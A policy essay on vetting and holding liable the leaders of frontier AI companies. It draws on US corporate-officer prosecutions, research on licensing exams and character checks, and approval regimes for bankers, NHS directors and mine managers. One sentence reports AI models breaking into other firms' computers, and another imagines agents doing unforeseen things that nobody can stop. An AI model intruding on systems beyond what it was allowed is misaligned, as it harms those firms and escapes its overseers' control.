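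The Court explained the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about both. Park asked his legal vice-president about Baltimore, who said the manager there was dealing with it. Inspectors still found signs of rodents there a few months later. A jury convicted Park on five counts, the judge fined him $50 for each, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

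Under this rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that a violation took place, that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. A senior title alone does not establish that responsibility and authority. If the executive produces evidence that he could not have prevented the violation even with the greatest care, prosecutors must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

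The rule is stricter than the "reasonable steps" that British regulators expect of senior bankers, who can usually delegate a problem to a competent person and follow it up. Park also relied on his subordinates, but their earlier failure in Philadelphia was a warning not to. Under this rule, an executive also gains nothing by staying ignorant, as he could if the law punished only those who knew about the misconduct.

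The penalties are usually modest. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a felony, which carries a longer sentence, requires an intent to defraud or mislead, or an earlier conviction. In 2015, a judge sentenced Jack DeCoster and his son Peter to three months each after eggs from their company caused a national outbreak of salmonella. Prosecutors had found no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences the next year. Critics of the doctrine think it wrong to imprison anyone for an offence that requires no knowledge of the wrongdoing.

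A version for AI would need a clearly defined offence, since California's frontier law penalises only the developer. A legislature could make it an offence to release a model without a required test or to give a regulator a false report. An inspector can establish that these things happened, just as an inspector can establish that a warehouse has rats. An offence of releasing an "unsafe" model would be much harder to apply, since experts might honestly disagree about whether the model was safe.

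The defence of powerlessness would also cause disputes, because a head of research might say she could not have stopped her AI agents from doing something nobody had foreseen. A legal duty to have a reliable way of stopping them would remove most of that excuse, and a system of senior-manager approval would need the same duty.

### What rules and punishment leave undone

Supporters of vetting can answer that punishment comes too late. The courts could punish the DeCosters because the country had survived the salmonella outbreak their eggs caused. A prison sentence would do little for the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to impose one. The threat of prison also deters only people who take it seriously. A founder who is sure that his model is safe, or that a worse company will build it first, may barely think about prison. A good vetting scheme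 would try to keep out overconfident people like this, among others.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) accepts part of this argument. It favours personal liability for executives because lawsuits take years and the resulting fines may be trivial to the companies. But it also calls for regulation to prevent harm where the threat of liability is not enough.

Rules made in advance still depend on people to carry them out. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed their own staff's safety warnings several months before the company's models broke into other firms' computers. An executive who dislikes a rule can often meet its wording without serving its purpose. He might hire the most agreeable auditor, give the testing team a week for a month's work, and keep the most dangerous model for internal use if the law covers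 only public releases.

Those who prefer to regulate companies have a good answer to the complaint about timing, because testing a model, like vetting an executive, happens before the harm. Testing also examines the dangerous technology itself. To make evasion harder, examiners could work inside the company, a public body could choose the auditor, and the law could protect employees who report a skipped test. A vetted executive would still need this supervision, because she would face the same pressure from investors and competitors. Vetting might even make the company less safe if inspectors trusted her because she had passed.

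This answer is convincing for any danger that a rule can describe, but weaker for dangers nobody foresaw. If a model behaves strangely halfway through a training run that costs a billion dollars, someone has to decide that night whether to stop, and there may be no relevant test. Neither side can settle by argument how much the outcome would depend on who that person was, because that is a factual question.

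A law could use both approaches, because each can supply the other with evidence. An outside auditor's reports would show a vetting authority how an executive had handled real warnings, which is more useful than what she says in an interview. The authority could also vet the directors on the safety committee, since they have to stand up to the chief executive. When a company submitted a model for testing, an approved executive could certify that the company had listed all its other powerful models, and she could lose her approval for leaving one out. The law would have to state that official approval is no defence in court. Otherwise an executive on trial could point out that the government had found her fit for the job.

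A conviction can also lead to a ban. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers to a misdemeanour over misleading claims about the drug. They did not admit to having known about the claims. The government then excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which largely shut them out of the American drug industry. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that such convictions could justify exclusion, but that officials had not properly explained the length of the ban.

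## Can a test show in advance who will lead badly?

The US government could exclude the Purdue executives because they had already pleaded guilty. Vetting is supposed to work before anything goes wrong, so it needs a test with predictive validity, meaning its results predict a person's later conduct or performance. No published study seems to have measured this for the leaders of AI companies. But researchers have followed school principals, financial advisers and lawyers for years, and psychologists have compared managers' personalities with how well they lead.

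On the whole, their results favour looking at what people have done over testing their knowledge or personality. But even a good test would often be wrong about the people it flagged, because really dangerous leaders are presumably rare.

### Knowledge examinations

Many American states require people to pass an exam before they can become school principals. The most common exam lasts four hours and has 100 multiple-choice and seven written questions on subjects such as safety, ethics and managing staff. In *Principal Licensure Exams and Future Job Performance*, Grissom, Mitani and Blissett (2017) matched 7,951 scores from Tennessee with records of what the candidates did next.

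The scores barely predicted who would be a good principal. New principals who did better than about five-sixths of the candidates got supervisor ratings that averaged 0.03 standard deviations higher than those of principals with average scores. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and the 51st percentile, and with 747 ratings the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Teachers did not think better of the high scorers either, and pupils in their schools made no more progress in reading or mathematics.

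School districts were still more likely to hire people with high scores, even though they usually didn't see the scores. So the exam may measure something that impresses interviewers but doesn't make anyone better at the job.

Licensing examinations are hard to evaluate because people who fail never get to show how they would have done in the job. Grissom and colleagues studied Tennessee, where until 2009 the pass mark for principals was so low that only 57 of 4,104 attempts fell below it. This let them compare principals who would have failed under a stricter mark with those who would still have passed. At the mark the test's makers recommend, those who would have passed had ratings 0.09 standard deviations higher. But the true difference could plausibly have been anything from 0.22 lower to 0.40 higher, so the examination might have kept out some weak candidates. Among assistant principals,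 higher scores did go with slightly better ratings.

The cost was easier to see. Non-white candidates were 12 percentage points more likely to fail than otherwise similar white ones.

Bar exams are similarly poor at predicting misconduct. In the 1980s, four states stopped letting some law graduates practise without sitting the exam. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) uses this change to compare lawyers who had passed the exam with lawyers who had never taken it, and finds that both groups received public sanctions at similar rates in their first ten years. In California, lawyers with low scores get into trouble more often, but scores are only a modest guide to which lawyers will.

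An exam may still do some good by teaching people the rules. American investment advisers can qualify by passing an exam called the Series 66. Until 2010, 80 per cent of its questions were about rules and ethics. The share then fell to 50 per cent to make room for technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

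That is a large effect for an examination. The researchers think the older version changed advisers' ideas of what was acceptable, so the effect doesn't show that it was better at picking out honest people. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, adds that the change mattered most for the least experienced advisers and had little or no effect on those who had misbehaved in an earlier job. An ethics examination might therefore help a young founder, but it would probably do least for the people a regulator is most worried about.

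The study also found that advisers who had passed the older version of the test were more likely to leave a firm after a scandal, and that when more of them left, a scandal at the firm was more likely the next year. A regulator could treat similar departures among an AI company's safety staff as a warning sign, without having to judge anyone's character.

### Past records

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), which covers all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, reports that 7 per cent have a record of misconduct and about a third of those are repeat offenders. The strongest evidence for vetting in these studies comes from an earlier version of the paper, which found that advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

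About two-thirds of the advisers with an offence on record had only one, so a lifetime ban after the first would have removed three people for every one known to have offended again. Such a ban also could not have prevented the first offences. At some of the largest firms, more than 15 per cent of advisers had an offence on record, which suggests that an adviser's record partly reflects the employer.

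Advisers' misconduct records were public, yet PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* reports that 44 per cent of advisers with such a record found a new job within a year. This is a good argument for official vetting even without a better test, because a regulator could do some good just by acting on information that employers already have and ignore.

Records are much less useful when the misconduct is old, minor and unrelated to the job. American states check the character of everyone who wants to become a lawyer, asking about convictions, debts, driving offences and mental health. Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, and her collaborators Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman studied whether the answers predict later discipline. Among lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992, they compared 145 who had been disciplined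 by 2009 with 1,198 who had not.

Levin (2015), in *The Folly of Expecting Evil*, describes the results. The two groups had looked different from the start:

| Reported at application | Later disciplined | Never disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue credit accounts | 23.8% | 7.2% |
| Suspended driving licence | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| Criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% |

However, these differences were almost useless for decisions about individuals. When the researchers put all the information into a statistical model, it classified two of the 145 lawyers as more likely than not to face discipline.

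The main reason is that the bar disciplined only 2.4 per cent of the lawyers who joined in those years. At that rate, 240 of every 10,000 applicants would be disciplined. Based on the percentages in the table, rejecting everyone with overdue credit accounts would keep out 57 of those 240, along with 703 people who would never have been disciplined. LSAC's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline* points out that something that doubles a lawyer's risk is a strong predictor, but it raises the risk only to about 5 per cent, and hardly any regulator would turn someone away for that.

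Better information about applicants might have predicted discipline more accurately. The Connecticut bar relied on applicants to report their own convictions, and none of them admitted to cheating at university, although 40 to 60 per cent of American undergraduates in the late 1980s admitted to it in surveys. The complaints that led to discipline also came almost 11 years after admission on average. An investigator vetting the head of research at an AI company could ask about last year's safety tests rather than a speeding ticket from her student days.

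The timing of a test is still awkward for a new founder. Levin (2023), in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*, recalls the legal scholar Deborah Rhode's complaint that the bar's character check comes "both too early and too late." It comes before most applicants have felt the pressures of practice, and after they have spent years and a lot of money on training. Likewise, by the time a young founder has a record worth examining, investors may have put billions into her company.

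Experienced examiners may notice things that a statistical model misses. Florida admits some lawyers on condition that the bar monitors them, mostly because of past addiction or mental illness. It admitted 44 on these terms in 1998 and 1999 and later disciplined ten of them, or 23 per cent, nearly ten times the Connecticut rate. The examiners may have spotted a real risk, but Levin points out that the bar was watching these lawyers more closely than others and punished some for breaking the terms of their admission, for example by missing a drug test.

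Interviews have problems too. Character committees want to see remorse from applicants with a criminal past, but Levin cites research in which judges disagreed about what remorse looks like, and behaviour that convinced one judge put another off. Panel members interviewing a chief executive about an old scandal would probably disagree in the same way.

### Personality and integrity tests

The dispute over whether anyone can build a personality test that people can't fake would matter less if the traits had little to do with bad leadership, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined the results of 92 earlier studies on psychopathy and leadership. People with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, as Iowa State University (2018) reported, but the link was weak. They were also slightly less effective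 as leaders, according to Medical News Today.

A weak correlation is of little use for judging one person. Suppose that psychopathy has a correlation of 0.1 with bad leadership. If a board knew only that a candidate was in the more psychopathic half of the field, her chance of being in the worse half of leaders would be about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the board knew nothing about her.

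Studies of related traits have had similar results. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another review of many studies, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were neither better nor worse at leading. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) examined 245 samples totaling almost 44,000 people and found that psychopathic or Machiavellian people tended to do their jobs less well.

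These averages cover ordinary workers and managers, so they can't settle whether a very callous person in charge of a frontier developer would be dangerous. Effectiveness may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a ruthless chief executive could be extremely effective at releasing a dangerous model before a competitor does. In a post for SPSP, a society of psychologists, the researchers wrote that the ways organisations now choose leaders fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. But nobody has shown at what score a leader becomes too dangerous to appoint.

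Employers also use integrity tests, questionnaires meant to predict theft and other misconduct at work. Levin concludes from the research that the tests have only modest value. According to a study she cites, some people fake honesty on them, and the tests still flag too many honest people.

AI might make leadership tests cheaper. *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that South African researchers built from the written answers of 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs, who each responded to about 20 simulated business problems. For 1,168 new applicants, the system's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with those of three experienced human assessors.

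The system can roughly reproduce an expert's opinion, but we still don't know whether that opinion is right. The researchers also ran a test that included a real-world outcome, but it covered only 80 leaders from one manufacturing company. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of that size could easily produce any figure from zero to 0.4. The applicants wrote their answers between 2012 and 2021, before they could ask a chatbot to do it for them. Leaders of AI companies could do that now, and few people have access to better chatbots.

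### Why a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Suppose a regulator tests 200 candidates for powerful posts at AI companies, and ten of them are dangerous. The base rate, or the share of people with the trait the test looks for, is 5 per cent. The test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

It will flag seven of the ten dangerous candidates and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. That makes 26 people, of whom only 27 per cent are dangerous. Of the 174 who pass, three are dangerous. A better test that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless people would give very different results:

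| | 10% of harmless people flagged | 1% of harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people flagged | 7 | 7 |
| Harmless people flagged | 19 | about 2 |
| Share of flagged people who are dangerous | 27% | 79% |
| Dangerous people among those who pass | 3 of 174 (1.7%) | 3 of 191 (1.6%) |

A regulator that wants to be right about the people it rejects should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms. If the first test caught all ten dangerous people but still flagged 19 harmless ones, only 34 per cent of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

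Both imaginary tests are also much better than the real ones. Overdue credit accounts were one of the stronger warning signs in Connecticut, and a test based on them would have flagged 24 per cent of the lawyers who got into trouble and 7 per cent of the others.

The results also depend on what share of AI leaders are dangerous, which nobody knows. If only two of the 200 were dangerous, the first test would be right about 7 per cent of the people it flagged. If 40 were dangerous, it would be right about 64 per cent. People who disagree about how common dangerous leaders are will disagree about whether to trust a flag, even if they agree about how the test works.

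In the earlier example of eight developers with 12 listed posts each, a base rate of 5 per cent would mean about five dangerous people among the 96. The first test would flag about three of these five, along with about nine harmless people, so each company would lose an average of about one harmless leader.

Faking would make the test less accurate. Suppose three of the seven dangerous people whom the test would have caught learn to give the right answers. It now flags four dangerous people and the same 19 harmless ones, so only 17 per cent of the people it flags are dangerous. Of the 177 people who pass, six are dangerous, or 3.4 per cent, which isn't much lower than the 5 per cent among all candidates.

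A weak test is more useful if a flag leads to an investigation instead of a rejection. If investigators looked closely at the 26 people flagged, recognised 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly condemned 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they would reject between six and seven people, about 85 per cent of them dangerous. More than four of the original ten dangerous people would still get through. These figures assume that the investigators' mistakes are unrelated to the test's, which might not be true if they knew the scores and expected to find something.

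### When it pays to exclude someone anyway

A 27 per cent chance of being right sounds like a terrible basis for ending someone's career. But it may be enough if the possible harm is very large. Excluding a candidate is worthwhile when

(candidate's risk − replacement's risk) × harm > cost of exclusion.

Each risk here is the chance that the person will cause a disaster while in the post. The harms of excluding someone include losing a talented leader, waiting while the company finds another, and being unfair to a person who is probably harmless.

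Suppose a dangerous leader adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. A flagged candidate has a 27 per cent chance of being dangerous, so she adds 0.27 points on average. A replacement who has passed the test adds about 0.02. Choosing the replacement therefore lowers the risk by 0.25 points, which is worth $2.5 billion. If excluding the flagged candidate costs $500 million, the regulator should exclude her, even though she is probably harmless.

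If the disaster did $1 billion of damage, the minimum that counts as catastrophic under California's law, excluding her would be worth only $2.5 million, and the regulator should let her have the job. The benefit of excluding her would equal the cost at about $200 billion of damage. The size of the possible harm helps explain why a 5 per cent risk of discipline is a poor reason to reject a lawyer, whose typical offence might be neglecting a client's case, while a similar doubt could be a good reason to keep somebody from working with anthrax.

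How much exclusion reduces the risk depends as much on the replacement as on the candidate. The risk hardly falls if a founder who fails the test can pick an obedient successor. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that a dangerous leader adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster. If competition pushed every chief executive towards much the same decisions, the true figure might be a tenth of that, and the disaster would have to cost $2 trillion for exclusion to pay.

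A regulator who applied this formula mechanically would end up rejecting nearly everybody. Suppose the disaster would cost $50 trillion. Excluding a candidate would then be worthwhile if she were just 0.1 percentage points more likely to be dangerous than her replacement. Almost anything, even an overdue credit card bill, could suggest a difference that small.

The formula is sound, but it needs accurate inputs, and no test can measure a difference of 0.1 percentage points. A regulator should therefore ignore any difference smaller than the test's likely error, however terrible the possible disaster. Exclusion also does more harm as the regulator rejects more people, because the tenth-best candidate for head of safety may be much worse than the best.

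Exclusion also has to be better than the alternatives. If provisional approval under an independent chair could remove most of the extra risk, it would usually be the better choice when the evidence is weak, because the company would keep most of the benefit of having the candidate. The exception is when the candidate could easily replace the chair.

### Why there are too few chief executives to check a test

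To find out whether a test works, researchers must give it to many people and then wait to see which of them behave badly. Frontier developers have perhaps eight chief executives in total. In a group of eight, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 before statisticians would normally rule out luck, and no test in the studies above predicts conduct nearly that well.

A study would need about 190 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. If each of the eight chief executives stayed for five years, reaching that number would take more than a century. Even the 640 ratings in Tennessee were too few to show whether the principals' examination kept out weak candidates.

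An even bigger problem is that the test is meant to prevent catastrophes, and there may be none to study. If there were one, the whole case for the test might depend on one person's score. Researchers would have to study more common events instead, such as ignoring a safety warning or giving a regulator false information. These are reasonable substitutes, but a chief executive could avoid all of them and still make one disastrous decision.

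Researchers could also try the test on a larger group, such as bank executives or middle managers at AI companies. But the people who lead frontier developers are probably unusual. Nearly all of them may be highly ambitious and comfortable with risk, so a questionnaire that separates cautious from reckless middle managers might give every chief executive about the same score. Volunteers in a study also have much less reason to fake their answers than candidates do.

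Once a regulator starts using the test, it also can't learn how the people it rejects would have behaved in the job. Illinois refused to admit Matthew Hale, a white supremacist, as a lawyer, and he later went to prison for asking an FBI informant to kill a judge. As Levin says, nobody can know whether Hale would have acted differently if Illinois had admitted him, even though the refusal looks wise.

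Researchers could get better evidence by giving the test to several hundred managers at AI companies, sealing the results, and comparing them with the managers' conduct five years later. Tennessee's low pass mark did something similar by accident. But the researchers would have to promise not to act on the scores, even if one of the managers became a chief executive in the meantime. People would start faking their answers if the regulator used the scores early, so it would have to make five years of appointments without the test.

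## What happened where leaders already have to be approved

Studying industries whose leaders have needed approval for years is a quicker way to find out whether vetting works than sealing test scores for five years. Their history can show how often authorities reject people and whether unsuitable leaders get approved anyway. It cannot isolate the effect of the test, because governments usually introduced the test alongside inspections, technical rules and penalties.

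### Bank directors in Britain and the euro area

British regulators hardly ever refuse a senior banker. The PRA, one of the two regulators that approve them, decided or closed 2,370 applications for senior posts in the two years to February 2026 and refused none of them. Firms withdrew 91. The FCA, which handles many more firms, refuses a few. In 2020 it refused three applicants and firms withdrew 323 applications, according to its reply to a freedom of information request.

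The European Central Bank, or ECB, assesses the directors of the largest banks in the euro area, and publishes more about what it finds.

| Regulator and year | Applications for senior posts | Applications that did not succeed |
|---|---|---|
| PRA, 2024/25 | 1,120 closed | 60 withdrawn (5.4%), none refused |
| PRA, 2025/26 | 1,250 closed | 31 withdrawn (2.5%), none refused |
| FCA, 2023/24 | More than 6,000 approved | About 500 withdrawn, rejected or refused |
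| ECB, 2025 | 1,672 received | 30 withdrawn after supervisors raised serious concerns (1.8%) |

The FCA's figures for 2023/24 come from FIN's *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024).

The ECB had some concern about the candidate in 41 per cent of its assessments in 2025, most often about experience, conflicts of interest or whether the person had enough time for the job. It attached conditions, obligations or recommendations to 9 per cent of its decisions. For instance, a bank might have to train a new director or make her give up another board seat. The European test therefore leads mainly to corrections and rarely excludes anyone.

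If an AI regulator followed the ECB's pattern, it would approve about nine of the 96 leaders in the earlier example with conditions, and companies would withdraw two others. This would help if the problem with AI leaders were inexperience or too many outside commitments. It would help less with dishonesty, which was not among the ECB's most common concerns.

Action against people after approval is also uncommon. The FCA opened 12 enforcement cases against senior managers under the regime in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one between January and October 2024, according to data that the law firm HSF Kramer obtained. About 62,000 people held at least one approved senior post in 2023/24, so even 11 cases a year is fewer than one for every 5,000 people. The FCA said it was concentrating on fewer cases and finishing them faster.

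A few of the cases do resemble what might happen at an AI company. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use them for weeks. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. A head of safety who accepted a contractor's word that a model had passed its tests could be judged the same way.

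Jes Staley's case shows how late a ban can come. The regulators approved him as chief executive of Barclays in 2015. In 2018 they fined him for trying to identify a whistleblower, but let him stay in the job. The FCA later decided to ban him for misleading it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025, more than three years after he had left the bank.

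### Whether approval makes banks safer

It is hard to find good evidence that requiring approval for leaders makes banks take fewer risks. The PRA's policy statement *PS12/26* (2026) describes the senior managers regime as "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. The firms know their own staff, but they were answering their regulator, and better behaviour does not necessarily mean fewer bad loans.

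The regime's effect would be hard to measure because Britain also made banks hold more capital and separate their high-street business from investment banking in the same decade. The regime covered banks from 2016, insurers from late 2018 and most other financial firms from late 2019, so a researcher could look for changes at each of those dates. But the comparison would be rough because insurers and small investment firms take different risks from banks.

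Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have joined banks that were already riskier, or they may have understood the risks and judged that shareholders would gain from them. In either case, directors with financial expertise do not necessarily restrain risk-taking, so a competence test might not select for caution. Directors who know a great deal about machine learning might likewise be more confident about training a dangerous model.

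The reforms of 2025 and 2026 are meant to make the British regime quicker and cheaper. The regulators consulted on a first round in July 2025 and the PRA finalised its part in April 2026, but the larger changes need Parliament to act. The PRA's median time to decide on a senior manager has already fallen from 60 days to 36 in a year, while the number of withdrawals roughly halved. The published figures are consistent both with firms submitting better candidates and with faster examiners finding fewer problems.

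### The approval of Paul Flowers

The best-known failure of British vetting happened under the previous system. In 2010 the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former local councillor, and approved him as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. His only experience of working in a bank was a few years as a junior employee of NatWest about 40 years earlier.

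The regulator knew this but accepted Flowers because the bank would also appoint two deputy chairmen who understood finance. The bank belonged to a co-operative whose members elected many of its directors, and it wanted a chairman who could manage them. MPs later heard that Flowers had done well in the psychometric tests used to choose the chairman.

In June 2013 the bank revealed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers left. That November a committee of MPs asked him how large the bank's assets were. He said £3 billion, but the true figure was about £47 billion. Less than two weeks later a newspaper published a film of him buying illegal drugs, and he later pleaded guilty to possession. In 2018 the FCA banned him from the financial industry for his conduct as chairman, which included calling a premium-rate chat line on his work phone and discussing illegal drugs in his work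 email.

A proper test might not have saved the bank. Sir Christopher Kelly, who reviewed its failure in 2014, traced much of the lost money to its 2009 merger with the Britannia Building Society, which had made bad property loans. Flowers became chairman after the merger. The bank also had experienced executives whom the regulator had approved. In 2016 the PRA fined two of them, including the former chief executive, and barred them from senior posts. A better chairman might have asked harder questions and discovered the shortfall sooner, but could not have undone the merger.

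The arrangement with the deputies is the most useful part of the case for AI. The regulator saw a weakness and tried to make up for it by putting stronger people next to him, just as a regulator might approve a young founder on condition that the company appoints an experienced chair. But at the Co-operative Bank the experts were subordinate to the man whose gaps they were meant to fill. An AI regulator that used such a condition would need to give the experienced person some power of her own, such as control of the safety committee's agenda, and check after a few months whether anybody listened to her.

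### What a low refusal rate can mean

A regulator that refuses nobody may be running an empty formality, or it may be so respected that nobody unsuitable applies. The published statistics would be the same in either case. For example, two regulators could each approve all 1,250 applications they receive, even though banks in one country had already dropped 100 doubtful candidates because they expected a refusal, while banks in the other had dropped nobody because they knew that the regulator approved everyone.

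British firms must vet candidates before applying for approval, so they may drop doubtful ones early. Firms also have a strong reason to withdraw an application that is going badly, because a formal refusal is much more embarrassing. The ECB acknowledges that banks tend to withdraw a candidate when it signals that it is likely to refuse.

Company licences show that a regulator can be demanding without refusing applications. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, another freedom of information reply, records 14 cases involving applications from retail banks in 2020. None ended in refusal, but the applicants withdrew eight, more than half. The test for senior managers looks mild by comparison, with withdrawals of 2 to 5 per cent at the PRA. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because setting up a bank is harder than finding a qualified person to run an existing one.

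Withdrawals are also ambiguous, because a candidate may have taken another job or the firm may have reorganised the post. Across all the FCA's authorisation work, withdrawals fell from 809 in 2023/24 to 389 in 2025/26. FCA's *Theme 1* credits clearer guidance and better-prepared applicants, but withdrawals would also fall if the regulator became more lenient.

Better data could distinguish between the two explanations. A regulator could ask firms, in confidence, how many candidates they had dropped because of the test, and could publish the reasons for withdrawals. It could also give a sample of approved files to a second team of examiners who did not know the first decision. If the second team wanted to reject one in ten, the first was probably too lenient. With only 96 posts, an AI regulator could do this for every file.

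### Hospital directors in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) tried a fit and proper test for directors without a regulator to apply it. Patients at Stafford Hospital were severely neglected between 2005 and 2009, and a public inquiry recommended barring unfit directors from running any health-care organisation. The government promised that the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, would be able to bar them, but the regulations that took effect in November 2014 did not give it that power. Each NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other services, had to judge its own directors' fitness. The CQC checked only whether the trust had followed a proper procedure.

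In *A review of the Fit and Proper Person Test*, written for the government, the barristers Kark and Russell (2019) examined how the test had worked. They interviewed trust leaders, regulators and whistleblowers and sat in on an inspection. They found that the test did not ensure that directors were fit or stop those who had misbehaved from moving to another part of the health service.

Trusts were good at checking for what the review calls "barn door" problems, such as bankruptcy and criminal convictions. They were much worse at judging whether a director was competent, because the regulations set no criteria. A trust that was desperate to fill a post could lower its standards without breaking any rule. There were fewer than 3,000 directors at 229 trusts, but no one kept a central list of them, so each new employer had to vet a director from the beginning.

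Employers also hid what they knew. A trust that wanted to get rid of a director often agreed a settlement with a payment, a confidentiality clause and a bland reference. The next trust then hired the person without knowing what had happened. Inspectors said all this paperwork provided "a lot of reassurance, without assurance." When a complaint did surface, the new employer had to investigate events at an organisation that did not have to give it any documents. The chairman of one large trust described being told to look into a payment his director had allegedly made in a previous job.

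Kark and Russell wanted a central database, compulsory and honest references, defined standards of competence, and a new body that could bar directors for serious misconduct. They distinguished misconduct from incompetence because a struggling director might improve with training. They did not recommend that a regulator approve every appointment, because they feared that trusts would then feel less responsible for their choices. They also worried about making a hard job less attractive. More than a third of the trusts in one survey had a vacant executive seat on the board, and chief executives lasted less than three years on average.

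The government accepted five of the seven recommendations but left out the power to bar directors. A new framework introduced standard references and records of test results in 2023. Kark (2024), in *Witness Statement of Tom Kark KC*, thought the framework could do some good if trusts applied it properly. But he expected well-run trusts to find that they already did most of it, and badly run ones to treat it as a formality. He also pointed out that a doctor or nurse on a hospital's board can be struck off for serious misconduct, but an accountant on the same board cannot.

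In July 2025 the UK government decided to bar NHS leaders who commit serious misconduct. Its plan, *Leading the NHS* (2025), would let a professional regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council, ban board members and the people who report directly to them. Almost 5,000 people and organisations had answered a consultation, and 92 per cent wanted some regulation of managers, as did 79 per cent of the senior managers who replied. Ministers preferred a list of banned people to a register of qualified ones because a register would need approved courses and examinations for a very varied occupation. NHS Employers expected another formal consultation in late 2026. In September 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, still described the scheme as "proposed" (PSA, 2026), more than 12 years after the government first promised it.

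The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, part of a 2026 report on the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, accepts that the NHS doesn't have enough managers with the right skills. Neither that conclusion nor Kark and Russell's interviews measured the test's effect. No one has compared patients' survival under directors who would have passed a stricter test with survival under directors who would have failed it. Kark and Russell's review does establish that the test could not do its simplest job, which was to stop a known offender from getting another post.

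The NHS version is the easiest kind of vetting to write into an AI law. A legislature could require developers to certify that their leaders are fit and let an auditor inspect the certificates, but careful and reckless companies would both comply. AI companies have also used agreements that keep former staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise not to criticise it, and they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. An AI regulator would need a legal right to the information these agreements cover, or the references it received would be as uninformative as the ones hospitals wrote.

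### Administrators of American nursing homes

Federal law in the United States has required every state to license nursing home administrators since 1970. People who run hospitals generally do not need a licence. A nursing home administrator usually has to complete a set amount of education and a period of supervised training, and pass a national examination. The state can take the licence away.

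Licensing nursing home administrators did not end bad care. In 1986 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government, found that shockingly poor treatment was still common in many homes. Congress responded the next year with rules on the care itself, including limits on tying residents down and drugging them.

Researchers have since studied whether better-qualified administrators run better nursing homes. Trinkoff and colleagues (2015) found that fewer residents were in pain where the administrator had both a master's degree and a voluntary professional certificate, in addition to the licence. This may be because good homes attract well-qualified people. Every home must have a licensed administrator, so such studies can only compare licence-holders with one another and provide little evidence about the effect of the licence itself.

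Turnover may matter as much as qualifications. Castle (2001) surveyed 420 nursing homes and found that 43 per cent of administrators left in an average year. Homes with more turnover tended to have more residents with bedsores and more on psychiatric drugs. Here too, the poor care could be causing the turnover, because people leave badly run homes. But a licensing scheme that made it slow to replace a leader, or frightened good people away, could do harm that would not appear in its own statistics.

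The most worrying finding for AI concerns nursing homes bought by private-equity firms. Gupta, Howell and colleagues estimated that going to one of these homes raised the death rate of short-stay patients by about 11 per cent. Nurse staffing fell after the purchases. The homes had to employ a licensed administrator under both old and new owners, but this did not prevent the cuts. A licensed head of safety at an AI company would be in much the same position if a controlling founder halved the safety budget.

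### Colliery managers in Britain

Mining offers a longer record and a clearer outcome, because governments recorded deaths. The Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1872 required all but the smallest British coal mines to have a manager with a certificate of competency. Candidates sat an examination set by a local board that included mine owners, working miners and engineers. Men already managing a mine could get a certificate based on their service. If a manager proved incompetent or grossly negligent, an official inquiry could cancel his certificate.

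In the early 1850s, more than four of every 1,000 British coal miners died in accidents each year. By the first decade of the twentieth century, the figure was about 1.3. If the certificates caused even a small part of that fall, they saved many lives.

But the death rate had already dropped to about three per 1,000 by 1870, before anyone needed a certificate. Inspectors had been visiting mines since 1850. After 204 men and boys suffocated at Hartley colliery in 1862, when the only shaft was blocked, Parliament required new mines to have two. The Act of 1872 also set rules on ventilation, safety lamps and explosives. Mines later got stronger fans and safer explosives. Because so much else was changing, the national figures cannot show what effect the certificates had.

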